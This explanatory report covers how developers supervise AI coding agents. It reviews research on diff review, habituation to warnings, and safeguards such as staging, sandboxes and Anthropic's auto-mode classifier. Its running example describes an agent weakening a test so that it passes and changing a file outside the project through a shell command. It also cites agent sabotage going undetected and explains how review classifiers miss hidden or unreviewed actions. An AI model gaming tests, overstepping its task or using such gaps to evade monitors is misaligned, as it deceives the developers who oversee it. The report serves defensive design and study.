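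These cases show that a display can expose an unwanted change that the developer hadn't noticed. They don't give a detection rate, because there was no comparison group and nobody planted changes to count how many were missed. Ten of the 12 said the tool made them more confident in their own understanding, but confidence was a poor guide in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Eight found the maps most useful at particular moments, and developers mainly turned to them after a large change or a failed attempt to fix a bug. That is a reason to show people a good summary when they are ready to judge the work, instead of streaming every edit.

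Deliberately disguised changes are probably much harder to catch. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage inserted by an agent. Even when a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% accepted malicious code. The most common reason was that people had barely reviewed the code, followed by a plausible cover story. Their summary doesn't explain how the developers saw the edits, so we can't link the 94% to any particular form of display. The study does suggest that making code available to read is a weak defence against prompt injection.

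### What makes a diff hard to review

Research on code review gives a better idea of what happens as a diff grows, although most of it concerns changes that people wrote. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) analysed 330,343 pull requests that each changed at least two files. Each additional file lowered a given file's odds of receiving a review comment by about 8.7%. If that effect stayed constant, ten more files would cut the odds by about 60%.

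Fewer comments don't necessarily mean more missed faults, because a reviewer can read a file carefully and have nothing to add. The researchers also looked at whether the next pull request to change a file fixed a bug in it. This happened for 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of those in thirtieth, a small difference. Pull requests with about ten files did better than both very small and very large ones. So the evidence that long diffs spread attention more thinly is stronger than the evidence that they let more bugs through.

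An older experiment, *First Come First Served* (Fregnan et al., 2022), directly tested whether file order affects how well human reviewers find faults. It planted a fault in each of two files in a change and varied which file came first. One fault was a missing condition in a discount calculation, much like the web shop's. Of the participants who saw that file first, 61% found the fault, compared with 36% of those who saw it last. For the other fault, the figures were 52% and 43%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

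The same researchers found that test files had about half the odds of receiving any comment, after adjusting for position, number of changed lines and number of commenters. Review tools usually list files alphabetically, which puts `test_pricing.py` after `pricing.py`. A weakened test is therefore near the end of the list, in a kind of file that reviewers tend to comment on less.

Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues found agents' code harder to follow because they hadn't written it. They also felt they had to review everything again after each correction, since the agent might have changed something else. These extra rounds show up in project records. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that human reviewers exchange 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. To save time, some developers skimmed the code or took passing tests as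 proof that it was correct.

A diff may also leave out information a reviewer needs. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) draws on earlier research to argue that reviewers have to understand the surrounding project, which the changed lines don't explain. A diff of the web shop's settings file, for example, wouldn't show which other projects use it.

### Looking longer at code from an AI

Telling people that an AI wrote code affects how long they look at it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and swapped the labels between participants, which separated the effect of the label from any difference in the code.

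Participants' eyes rested longer on labelled passages. The increase was about 15 seconds, or 60%, for one 25-line passage and negligible for very short ones. Eye movements between resting points were about the same length with or without a label, which the researchers interpret as equally thorough reading. Several participants nevertheless believed they had been more careful with the AI's code. The researchers had planted faults in the files but didn't measure how many people found them, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

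The labels included the instruction that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 participants used it in their review. Seven of them treated it as a requirement and looked back and forth between the instruction and the code. People need to make that comparison to notice an edit outside the request, so showing the original request next to the diff seems worthwhile, as it did for the prompts that Hossain and colleagues tested.

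### The web shop's three edits in a diff

The correction to `pricing.py` would be easy to review, because the diff would show the discount rule that the developer wanted.

The weakened test would be easy to see but could still look plausible. Tests often change along with the code, so seeing a test file in the list of edits wouldn't raise much suspicion. To notice the problem, the developer would have to compare the old and new assertions and realise how little the new one checks. If the agent described the edit as allowing for rounding, the change might sound sensible.

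Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers whether LLM-generated assertions correctly described what a function did. Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, with similar confidence in both cases. They spent an average of 97 seconds on incorrect assertions they accepted and 123 seconds on those they caught. Plain-English explanations didn't improve their accuracy overall, and participants were more confident with an incomplete explanation than with none.

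An incorrect assertion in that study would reject some correct results, whereas the web shop's new assertion, "less than €200", accepts the correct €180 but also many wrong totals. Kaufman and colleagues also asked participants how completely each assertion captured the function's behaviour. For the correct assertions, these ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with the number of artificial bugs the assertion could catch. A developer looking at a diff has one advantage over those participants, because the stricter old line is next to the new one. But this only helps if the developer reads the diff, and they have less reason to read it when the tests pass.

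The change to the settings file should be the easiest of the three to recognise as out of place, since the developer asked for a pricing fix and the file isn't part of the shop or its tests. But the agent made the change with a shell command, and the file is outside the project folder, so the change wouldn't appear in VS Code's list of pending edits or the project's Git diff. The developer's best chance of noticing it would be to spot the command in the live trace.

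## Why does attention to prompts fade, and what slows the decline?

Suppose the web shop's developer switches to Manual mode and approves 60 sensible actions before lunch. The next prompt shows the edit that weakens the test, and the developer approves that too. One possible reason is habituation, the decline in a person's response to a repeated stimulus. The developer may also have learned to expect harmless prompts, or may be relying too much on an agent that is usually right. A remedy for one of these causes may not help with the others, and a log can't be used to tell them apart because it would contain the same approval in each case.

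| Cause | What the developer does at the 61st prompt | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Barely looks, and couldn't say afterwards which file it named | A break, or a prompt that looks different |
| Expecting no harm | Sees that a test is changing, but assumes it's fine because the last 60 actions were | Fewer needless prompts |
| Overreliance | Finds the new assertion odd, but decides the agent must have a reason | Evidence that doesn't come from the agent |

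These predictions are inferences from research on other warnings, mostly in web browsers and on phones. The causes can reinforce each other, since someone who expects no harm has little reason to look closely.

### What repetition does to attention

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, scanned the brains of 15 people once a day for five days while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Each day the participants looked at 260 images, 160 of which were security warnings, for three seconds each. Activity in the brain's visual areas fell as participants saw the same warnings again. Their eyes also stopped at fewer points, 9.1 per image on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight but still declined over the five days.

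Attention can start to drop almost at once. *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (Schneier, 2015) quotes the abstract of an earlier scanner study that reports a dramatic fall in visual processing after only the second exposure. Anderson, Vance and colleagues found a similar decline for pictures of ordinary software, but a steeper one for security warnings. They concluded that habituation is a natural result of how the brain works and doesn't show that users are lazy.

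Looking less at a familiar warning does no harm if the person still makes the right choice. To test whether people do, Vance and colleagues ran a three-week field experiment with 102 Android users. Each weekday, participants had to download three apps from an app store that the researchers secretly controlled, then rank them. Before each download, a prompt listed the permissions the app requested. Participants had passed a quiz on four permissions they were supposed to refuse, including "Delete your photos", and more than a third of the prompts contained one of them.

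At first, participants refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same design refused only 55%, although they had seen fewer than five prompts per weekday on average. The researchers' statistical model gives the rate of decline for this group, other things being equal:

odds of refusing after n prompts = starting odds × e^(−0.027n)

The odds of refusing are the chance of refusing divided by the chance of accepting. Each prompt lowers these odds by only about 2.7%, but they fall by about 85% over 71 prompts, the average per participant. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds of refusing the next risky app, although that estimate is imprecise.

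Habituation may not explain the whole decline. Nothing bad happened to participants who installed a risky app, so they could have learned that the prompts didn't matter. But participants whose prompts kept changing in appearance also faced no consequences, and they still refused 76% of risky apps after three weeks. The 21-point gap between the groups is therefore good evidence of habituation, while the smaller fall from 87% to 76% among participants with changing prompts could have either cause.

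Habituation to one message can also spread to similar ones. Vance, Eargle and colleagues argue in *The Fog of Warnings* that getting used to unimportant notifications may also make people pay less attention to security warnings. If the same is true of agents' prompts, a developer who has approved `npm test` all morning could pay less attention to a prompt for a deletion, even the first of the day. Many harnesses show both prompts in much the same box.

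### Learning that nothing bad happens

People can notice a warning and still ignore it. In an experiment summarised in CybSafe's *Don't work. Can't work?*, 120 people testing an online tool got a warning about a PDF download. All of them noticed it and 81.7% downloaded the file anyway, so making the warning more visible would have done little to stop them. Vance and colleagues report that 56% of those who ignored the warning later blamed their daily exposure to warnings in general.

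Browser records show a similar pattern on a much larger scale. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Some appeared when the browser couldn't verify a website's certificate, the digital document that proves the site's identity. In Chrome, the most common of these certificate warnings was for an untrusted issuer. It made up 56% of the total, and users clicked through it 81.8% of the time. Warnings for expired certificates made up 17.6%, and users clicked through them 57.4% of the time. Users also dismissed the more common warning faster.

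Akhawe and Felt see this as a sign of warning fatigue. That is plausible, but users may also have learned that untrusted-issuer warnings are usually false alarms. The browser often couldn't tell an attack from a badly configured website, and the records don't show which warnings were justified.

Rare dangers are also easier to miss. In laboratory search tasks, people overlook a larger share of targets when few images contain one, partly because they stop searching sooner and report that nothing is there. Baggage screeners face the same problem. If this carries over to prompts, users might miss a larger share of bad edits when a more reliable agent proposes fewer of them, though the total number missed could still fall.

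Skipping prompts can even be reasonable. Suppose one prompt in 200 shows an unwanted action and reading each prompt takes eight seconds, about what Yan's participants spent when they had to answer every prompt. The developer would read for almost 27 minutes per unwanted action. If they recognised and refused 60% of these actions, stopping each one would take about 44 minutes of reading. That is too long to spend preventing a misplaced comment but very little to save a year of lecture notes, and the developer doesn't know in advance which prompt matters.

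### Trusting something other than the prompt

Making people read the important words doesn't guarantee that they will act on them. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, paid people online to review three games. The third game's website showed what looked like a Windows prompt to install a browser plugin. Some participants saw the publisher listed as "Microsoft Corporation", and others saw "Miicr0s0ft Corporation".

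One version of the prompt made participants retype the publisher's name before they could install the plugin. Of the 96 people who saw a misspelled name in this version, 31 typed it and went ahead. When the researchers later asked who the publisher was, 23 of the 31 picked the misspelled name from a list. Some may have thought installing the plugin was harmless. In the pilot tests, people who had noticed the misspelling but installed the software anyway often said their antivirus program would protect them.

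Familiarity can have a similar effect. Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues found in *Your Reputation Precedes You* that Chrome users clicked through malware warnings about twice as often for websites they had visited before. People tended to think a warning about a well-known site was probably a mistake. That assumption can be reasonable, but attackers sometimes compromise legitimate websites.

Research on automation has repeatedly found that people check a system less closely after it has worked well for a long time. The same is probably true of developers whose agent has made 60 good edits. They may also rely on Git or a second model that reviews the edits to catch whatever they miss. But Git won't show changes to files outside the repository, and the reviewing model may let a doubtful edit through because it leaves the final check to the user.

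Technical skill doesn't necessarily make people more cautious. In Akhawe and Felt's data, Linux users clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, though Linux offers no special protection against phishing. But Linux users were more cautious than Windows users about Chrome's malware warnings. Operating system is also only a rough guide to skill, so this is weak evidence about developers.

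### Warnings that most people obeyed

It would be wrong to conclude that people ignore every warning. Akhawe and Felt found large differences between them:

| Browser warning | Share clicked through |
|---|---|
| Firefox: malware | 7.2% |
| Firefox: phishing | 9.1% |
| Chrome: phishing | 18.0% |
| Chrome: malware | 23.2% |
| Firefox: unverified certificate | 33.0% |
| Chrome: unverified certificate | 70.2% |

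All six warnings filled the page and made the user choose, so forcing a decision can't explain why some worked much better than others. Accuracy more likely explains the difference. The malware and phishing warnings relied on a list with very few errors, while badly configured websites set off many of the certificate warnings.

Repetition probably mattered too. Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a site's certificate, but Chrome warned them again on every visit. The repeated warnings also make the two browsers' click-through rates harder to compare. Someone who turns back from one site but visits another nine times has a click-through rate of 90% in Chrome and 50% in Firefox, despite making the same decisions. Chrome also blocked some important sites without offering a choice, which could account for as much as 15 points of the 37-point gap.

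The design of a warning affected how often users heeded it, even when the danger was the same. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues redesigned Chrome's certificate warning. They turned the safe choice into a bright blue button and hid the link to proceed behind the word "Advanced". In a controlled experiment on early versions of Chrome, the share of warnings that users heeded rose from 30.9% to 58.3%. New wording in the old design raised it only to 32.1%.

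After Google released the new design to everyone, the rate rose from 37% to 62%, and more than four months later it was still 61%. That is encouraging, but most users saw no more than one of these warnings a month, so the result doesn't show whether the gain would last if people saw them often.

The redesign persuaded people to turn back but did little to help them understand why. In a separate survey, the researchers asked what might happen if someone ignored the warning while checking email. With the new wording, 49.2% gave the right answer, up from 37.7%, but the question had only two options.

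Later research also suggests that inattention is not the only reason people ignore warnings. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Malkin and Egelman, 2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users when they met a real warning. People gave many reasons for heeding or ignoring it, and the reasons varied with the situation. No single failure, such as habituation, was dominant. A survey could underestimate habituation because people may not realise they are habituated, but the result fits the idea that rare and well-designed warnings can keep people's attention.

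### What redesigned prompts can achieve

Bravo-Lillo and colleagues also tested which dialog designs people still notice after many repetitions. They asked people to answer the same dialog as many times as they could in five minutes. At first, a status line showed only how many dialogs the participant had dismissed, and "Yes" was the only available answer. Later, an instruction to choose "No" appeared there. With an ordinary dialog, 14% of participants followed the instruction the first time they saw the dialog with it, and 61% never followed it.

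The first four rows of the table below show the share of people who obeyed at once in that experiment. The last two rows come from the Android experiment and the Chrome redesign.

| Change to the prompt | Result without it | Result with it | How long the gain lasted | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow text on black for the key line | 14% | 15% | No gain after repetition | No added wait |
| Moving highlight, then a delay | 14% | 59% | Minutes of repetition | A few seconds per prompt |
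| Swiping the mouse across the key line | 14% | 58% | Minutes of repetition | An extra action each time |
| Retyping the key line | 14% | 73% | Minutes of repetition | The slowest on first use |
| Changing the prompt's appearance | 55% refused | 76% refused | Three weeks, with some decline | No measure of annoyance |
| Making the safe choice prominent | 31% heeded | 58% heeded | Over four months, with few repetitions | Harder to dismiss false alarms |

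The yellow text seemed to work well in the plugin experiment, where participants saw the prompt only once. Of those who saw the yellow text, 39% installed the suspicious plugin, compared with 61% of those who saw the ordinary prompt. After minutes of repetition, the yellow text made almost no difference, so a designer who tests a new prompt only on first-time users could easily overestimate how much it will help.

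The designs that kept working all made people wait or do something with the key line before they could continue. Participants had gone through these steps in every earlier dialog too, so the gains weren't just due to surprise. But the task took minutes, and participants had no other work to finish. A developer who has to swipe across a file name 100 times a day might also learn to do it without reading.

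A good prompt should also help people tell bad requests from good ones. The ordinary plugin prompt barely did this, since 61% of people installed the suspicious plugin and 63% the genuine one. With the moving highlight and a five-second delay, installs of the suspicious plugin fell to 31%, while installs of the genuine one stayed nearly the same at 60%.

Longer delays may mainly put people off. In another experiment, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues used a prompt that asked either for permission to store a website cookie or for access to every file on the computer:

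| Version of the prompt | Allowed the cookie | Allowed access to all files |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57% | 51% |
| Highlight and 5-second delay | 36% | 27% |
| Highlight and 10-second delay | 24% | 19% |
| Retyping the permission | 23% | 7% |

With the 10-second delay, far fewer people gave access to all their files, but about as many gave up on the harmless request. The groups for the three modified prompts had only 28 to 37 people each, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Only retyping did significantly better than the ordinary prompt at separating the two requests, and only when the researchers excluded people who knew what they were allowing.

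Extra clicks seem to be a weaker remedy. Chrome's malware and phishing warnings took two clicks to dismiss and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users clicked through more often. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make one decision and then click as many times as needed. Felt and colleagues cite other tests in which such hurdles raised the rate at which people heeded warnings by 2–15%, so extra clicks may help a little.

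Varying a prompt's appearance has better support. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) found, using brain scans and mouse movements, that people habituated more slowly to a warning that kept changing. The later Android experiment used 16 variations, half of them animated, and every participant in that group noticed the changes. The researchers didn't report whether people found them irritating. An animated prompt every few minutes would probably annoy a developer, who might then turn prompts off.

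Showing fewer prompts addresses the problem more directly. *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) compared four levels of exposure to a dialog. As Vance and colleagues summarise the result, the share of people who immediately noticed a change fell to a third when the dialog was shown more often. Fewer prompts also save time, unlike delays and typing, but the harness then has to determine which actions can go ahead without one.

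Software can repeat prompts less often by remembering the user's earlier answer. *A Week to Remember* (Weinberger, 2016) describes a field experiment that compared six policies for how long a browser should remember that a user had ignored a certificate warning. Asking again too soon about a false alarm makes the browser seem less trustworthy, but remembering the decision forever can make one mistake permanent. An agent's "always allow" option involves the same tradeoff.

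Better timing may help without reducing the number of prompts. Pindrop, a voice-security company, reported on a talk in which Vance described work with Google's Chrome team to find moments when a warning would interrupt people less, such as after a video or while a page was loading. Users were significantly less likely to ignore a message at these moments, but Pindrop didn't report the size of the effect or whether it lasted.

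### From browser warnings to file edits

The Android experiment is probably the best guide to how attention to an agent's prompts would change over time, because people answered prompts on their own phones over several weeks. But they saw about 71 prompts in three weeks, and a developer can get that many in a single session, so attention would probably fade faster with an agent. The Android formula can't reliably predict that nobody would refuse anything after 500 prompts, because the researchers didn't test anything close to that number.

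File-edit prompts also vary more than most warnings, because each diff is different, but this may not prevent habituation. The permissions in the Android prompts varied from app to app too, and refusals still fell when the design stayed the same. A developer may likewise get used to the box and its buttons and stop noticing that the file name has changed.

Refusing is also harder for someone using an agent. A person who turns back from a suspicious website can often find another, and the Android participants could pick a different app from the day's list. But if the web shop's developer refuses the agent's change, the test they asked it to fix still fails. The developer may therefore be less willing to refuse than the people in these experiments, even when paying as much attention.

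Chrome's most successful change would be hard to copy in an agent harness. Chrome's designers could push everyone towards the safe button because they wanted users to turn back from every certificate warning. But most agent edits are wanted, and a harness usually can't identify the ones that aren't. A large "Refuse" button with the approval hidden under "Advanced" would stop more bad edits, but it would also block good ones and give developers another reason to switch to auto-approval.

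Highlighting the decisive detail is more promising for some edits than for others. It worked in the experiments partly because the researchers knew which line mattered. A harness can reliably highlight a path outside the project or a pending file deletion, but it is much less likely to identify the change from "exactly €180" to "less than €200" as the important part of a 40-line diff.

Making the user type something to confirm an action seems worth the trouble only when the action is rare and hard to undo. It would have been worth a few seconds for William Baude to type the name of his syllabus before an agent could delete it. Typing `test_pricing.py` would make the web shop's developer aware that a test was about to change, but not that the change would weaken it. The developer would learn nothing from typing `make package` about the files it deletes.

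## What can protect files with fewer prompts?

A prompt for `make package` interrupts the developer and still doesn't show which files the command deletes. A harness can protect files without asking about every action. It can ask only at selected points, keep changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them, run commands in a sandbox, or have a second model decide whether to allow an action.

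| Approach | What it can prevent | What it leaves to the user | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking at selected points | The selected actions, if the user refuses them | Judging those actions | The harness selects the wrong actions, or the user approves a bad one |
| Staging with undo | Lasting damage to files | Reviewing the changes before they become permanent | The user accepts a bad change, or a secret has already left the computer |
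| Sandbox | Changes and connections outside its limits | Deciding on exceptions | A command does damage inside the limits, or the user turns the sandbox off |
| Automated review | Actions that the reviewing model blocks | Checking whatever it lets through | The command's text hides the harm, or the model assumes consent that the user never gave |

### Choosing when to ask

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) treats confirmation as a scheduling problem. Checking every step is slow, but if the user checks only at the end, one early mistake can spoil all the later work. The goal is to time checks so that the user finishes the task correctly as quickly as possible.

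In an initial observational study, eight people each supervised agents on five tasks, such as planning a trip or processing invoices. They usually checked whether the result was right and, if it wasn't, went through the agent's steps from the beginning to find the first mistake. Then they told the agent how to correct it and waited while the agent redid the work.

The model adds up the expected time for these stages. If the user last checked step i and will next check step j, the expected time to finish is:

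T(i, j) = check + P(no mistake) × R(j) + Σ P(first mistake at m) × [diagnose + correct + redo + R(m − 1)]

Here m is the step with the first mistake, the sum covers every step from i + 1 to j, and R is the shortest expected time to finish from a given step. A program works backwards from the end of the task, choosing the next check that gives the lowest total.

Suppose a task has 12 steps of 10 seconds each, and the agent makes a mistake at step 2. If the user checks only at step 12, the agent has to redo 11 steps, which takes 110 seconds. If the user checks at step 4, the agent has to redo only three steps, which takes 30 seconds.

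The main experiment had 48 participants and used simulated agents for online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Each person did every type of task both with scheduled checks and with a single check at the end. The scheduled checks cut the average time by 13.5%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 participants preferred them. They reduced the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

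These results support checking a few times during a long task, especially near the start, but they don't show that the schedule would catch more unwanted file changes. None of the tasks involved file edits, and in the model, anyone who checks a step judges it correctly. Six of each participant's seven trials contained a mistake, so people had good reason to look closely.

The agents in the experiment were far less reliable than today's best. In the cooking game, each step had a 93% chance of being right, which gives about a 31% chance of completing all 16 steps without a mistake. At 99.9% per step, the chance would be about 98%, and a schedule designed only to minimize time would probably include few checks before the end. That makes sense if the agent can redo its work, but not if it might delete the only copy of a file.

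### Asking when an action can't be undone

Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems should account for more than time, and that some high-stakes actions may need a check however accurate the agent is. In the invented example above, preventing one unwanted action took about 44 minutes of reading prompts. That is worthwhile only if the action would take longer to put right, as when someone would have to rewrite a year of lecture notes rather than restore a line from Git in seconds.

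The type of operation doesn't reliably predict how much harm a change will do. Deleting a folder of build files may do no harm, because the next build recreates them, while editing `.env` can destroy the only copy of a password. A harness should therefore check whether a recoverable copy exists. It shouldn't rely on the agent for this, because the agent can be wrong. For example, William Baude's agent told him his files were gone for good when Dropbox still had them. Salerno and colleagues also recommend making it clearer to users whether they can reverse an action.

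The harness also has to recognise which actions have serious consequences. Yan tested whether a language model could do this from the names and descriptions of 120 tools that people had already labelled. When a simulated rule banned one kind of action, such as deletion, the model's labels let through 14% of the banned tools and blocked 4% of the permitted ones. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%.

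Even in auto mode, Claude Code now asks for confirmation before running an `rm` or `rmdir` command that it recognises would delete the home folder, the working folder or another critical location. The prompt appears in the terminal, and Claude Code refuses the command if nobody answers within two minutes. This should catch the mistake with the unescaped tilde. But Anthropic warns that the check can miss commands and that other programs can delete the same folders. A deletion script like the one in the September case might therefore get past it.

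Showing people fewer prompts doesn't guarantee better decisions, since Yan's participants were no stricter when a model had removed the routine ones. Filtering prompts mainly saves time, and it lets designers make the remaining ones more informative.

### Holding changes until the user accepts them

YoloFS, the file system that Zhong and colleagues built for agents, lets most commands run and asks the user to review the result. For `make package`, it would work like this:

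1. The command runs, but YoloFS writes its changes to a separate store. The agent sees the changed project, while the real files stay as they were.
2. YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, modified or deleted. If the list looks wrong, the agent can go back to an earlier snapshot and try something else.
3. If a command tries to open a file that no rule covers, such as one in the home folder, YoloFS pauses it and asks the user about that file. The user can answer once or save a rule for the path.
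4. At the end, the user sees the combined changes and can commit them, discard them or leave them for later.

The list in step 2 would include the deletion of `test_pricing.py` and `.env`, which the prompt for `make package` left out. The agent can't commit its own changes or approve its own requests for access.

Zhong and colleagues call step 3 progressive permission. Users add rules as the agent reaches new files, so they don't have to predict everything a task will need. A rule can allow access, deny it, make files read-only, or require approval either before every access or only before changes. A rule for a folder covers everything inside unless a more specific rule overrides it. Since the rules apply to paths, rewording a shell command doesn't bypass them.

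Claude Code had earlier let the damage happen in 10 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. When the researchers gave it the same tasks with YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight, without any instruction to look for destructive changes. In one, a code formatter had deleted two documents, and the agent restored them and then read the script.

In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. For example, a deployment script deleted the source folder after copying it, and the agent took this for a normal part of deployment. The changes were only staged, so the real files were still intact, but a person would have had to notice the changes and reject them. The experiment didn't test whether people would do this.

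A second test used 112 routine tasks, each with a single operation such as copying or deleting a file:

| System | Tasks completed | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code alone | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved the interruptions without reducing Claude Code's success rate. Most of the difference came from work inside the project, where YoloFS never prompted the user and Claude Code did so 0.8 times per task. But the count includes only the moments when the agent couldn't continue without the user, so it leaves out the final review, which may be long.

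YoloFS runs only on Linux. Other file systems, such as ZFS, can also restore old versions, but rolling back a whole file system may discard the user's own recent work along with the agent's. Claude Code's copies of edited files and Git are easier to use but protect less.

### Why undo can't recall a secret

Undo restores the contents of a file, so it doesn't help if an agent reads a password from `.env` and sends it to an attacker without changing the file. The only remedy is to cancel the password and create a new one, and the attacker may already have used the old one.

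A harness therefore has to stop the agent from reading the secret or stop the secret from leaving the computer. YoloFS takes the first approach and asks before a command opens a file in the home folder. If a malicious software package tries to read the user's SSH key, which gives access to other computers, the prompt names the key file. This is much more useful than a prompt for the build command that started the package. But by default YoloFS allows operations inside the project without asking, so the developer would need a separate rule to stop commands from reading the shop's `.env`.

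### Limiting what a command can reach

A sandbox can block both unwanted changes and leaks. Zed has run its agent's shell commands in a sandbox by default since version 1.14. Unless the user grants more access, commands can't change anything outside the project, write to the `.git` folder or use the network. The operating system enforces these limits, so they still apply if the agent tries a different command or a script.

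In the web shop, this sandbox would have stopped the shell command that changed the settings file in the home folder. The agent could then have asked for wider access, and the developer would have seen what access it was requesting and why. The sandbox wouldn't have stopped `make package` from deleting files inside the project. It also doesn't apply to Zed's editing tool, so the agent could still have weakened the test.

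A sandbox can also block legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues collected reports of sandboxes blocking tests, builds and access to graphics processors. Harnesses often respond by offering to run the failed command again without the sandbox. The user then has to judge the command in an ordinary confirmation prompt, and repeated prompts give people a reason to turn the sandbox off. Claude Code has a strict mode that doesn't allow such retries.

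A sandbox can also fail when the user approves an exception for a folder. If an attacker replaces that folder with a link to another one, the command might gain access to files that the prompt didn't show. Zed checks for this and refuses to run the command, but the example shows how much a sandbox depends on details that users can't inspect.

### How auto mode reviews actions

In Claude Code's auto mode, a reviewing model that Anthropic calls a classifier makes most of the decisions. Anthropic released the mode as a preview in March 2026 and to all users in July, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026).

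Actions fall into three tiers. Read-only tools and actions covered by the user's narrow rules usually run immediately. Edits inside the project, except to files on the protected list, also skip the classifier because Anthropic expects users to review them through version control. The classifier judges most other actions, including shell commands and changes outside the project.

The weakened test is an ordinary project edit, so auto mode would allow it without review. An edit to `.env` would also pass, since the file isn't on the protected list. Anthropic's reason for skipping review doesn't apply to that file, because Git usually ignores it and so can't restore it.

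*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode with requests that left the permitted target or scope unclear. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, 93 of the 253 actions that changed something (36.8%) were file edits that skipped the classifier. The classifier therefore missed every unsafe edit among them.

The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision on each action that reaches it, leaning towards blocking. If it decides to block, it reviews the action with more careful reasoning. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which could lead it to approve something dangerous. It also doesn't receive the contents of files and web pages that the agent reads, so instructions hidden there can't reach it directly.

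Anthropic reported these error rates in March:

| Actions tested | Number | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by employees | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send out data | 1,000 | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

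The second stage removes most of the false alarms but misses more of the dangerous actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the user's request as consent to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) might not mean that it can overwrite the project's history.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code starts asking the user again. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and that switching to it is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt.

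### Comparing the classifier with people

The classifier's 17% miss rate isn't directly comparable with the 40% of overreach that Yan's participants approved, because they judged different actions. The classifier's test used real incidents at a software company, while Yan's participants judged invented actions such as buying travel insurance, which some of them may have wanted.

The 52 incidents weren't a representative sample either. Anthropic took them from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample excludes actions that nobody noticed and includes some that an employee had already rightly refused. The sample is also small. If the classifier missed nine of the 52, its true miss rate for similar actions could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

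In August, Anthropic published a fair comparison, which tested confirmation prompts and auto mode on the same actions. A research company hired 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. Once in each session, it replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. They refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%).

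Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. Blocking every command that either one rejected would have stopped 943, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. The testers refused about 17% of commands early in a session but only about 5% after at least 50 prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed the same.

This is strong evidence that routine prompts can be a very weak safeguard. But the testers weren't protecting their own files, and people might be more careful with real work. Anthropic, which makes auto mode, doesn't list the commands or report how many harmless ones each side stopped. The experiment also used shell commands, so it doesn't show how often people would refuse a harmful diff.

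Anthropic's other evidence is less direct. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In a separate test, no prompt injection succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded with permission checks bypassed, so most of the protection came from the models themselves.

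Anthropic has kept changing the system, so the March error rates don't describe the current version. The classifier now receives the project's Git status before a command that could discard uncommitted work, and its default rules block actions that would irreversibly destroy files that existed before the session. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

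### Showing the reviewer what a command does

Auto mode's classifier can judge `make package` only from the conversation and the commands, so it may miss a deletion hidden in a script. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called Caper that runs the command before deciding on it.

Caper saves the state of an isolated copy of the project. It then runs the agent's command there with the network off and records which files the command changes, which secrets it reads and which connections it attempts. A language model receives a short report of these effects along with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved state and tells the agent why.

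The researchers built 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each had a harmless twin with the same request and the same command, so a reviewer who saw only the text had no way to tell them apart. They then gave the same reviewing model different information:

| What the reviewing model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins with a needed command blocked |
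|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
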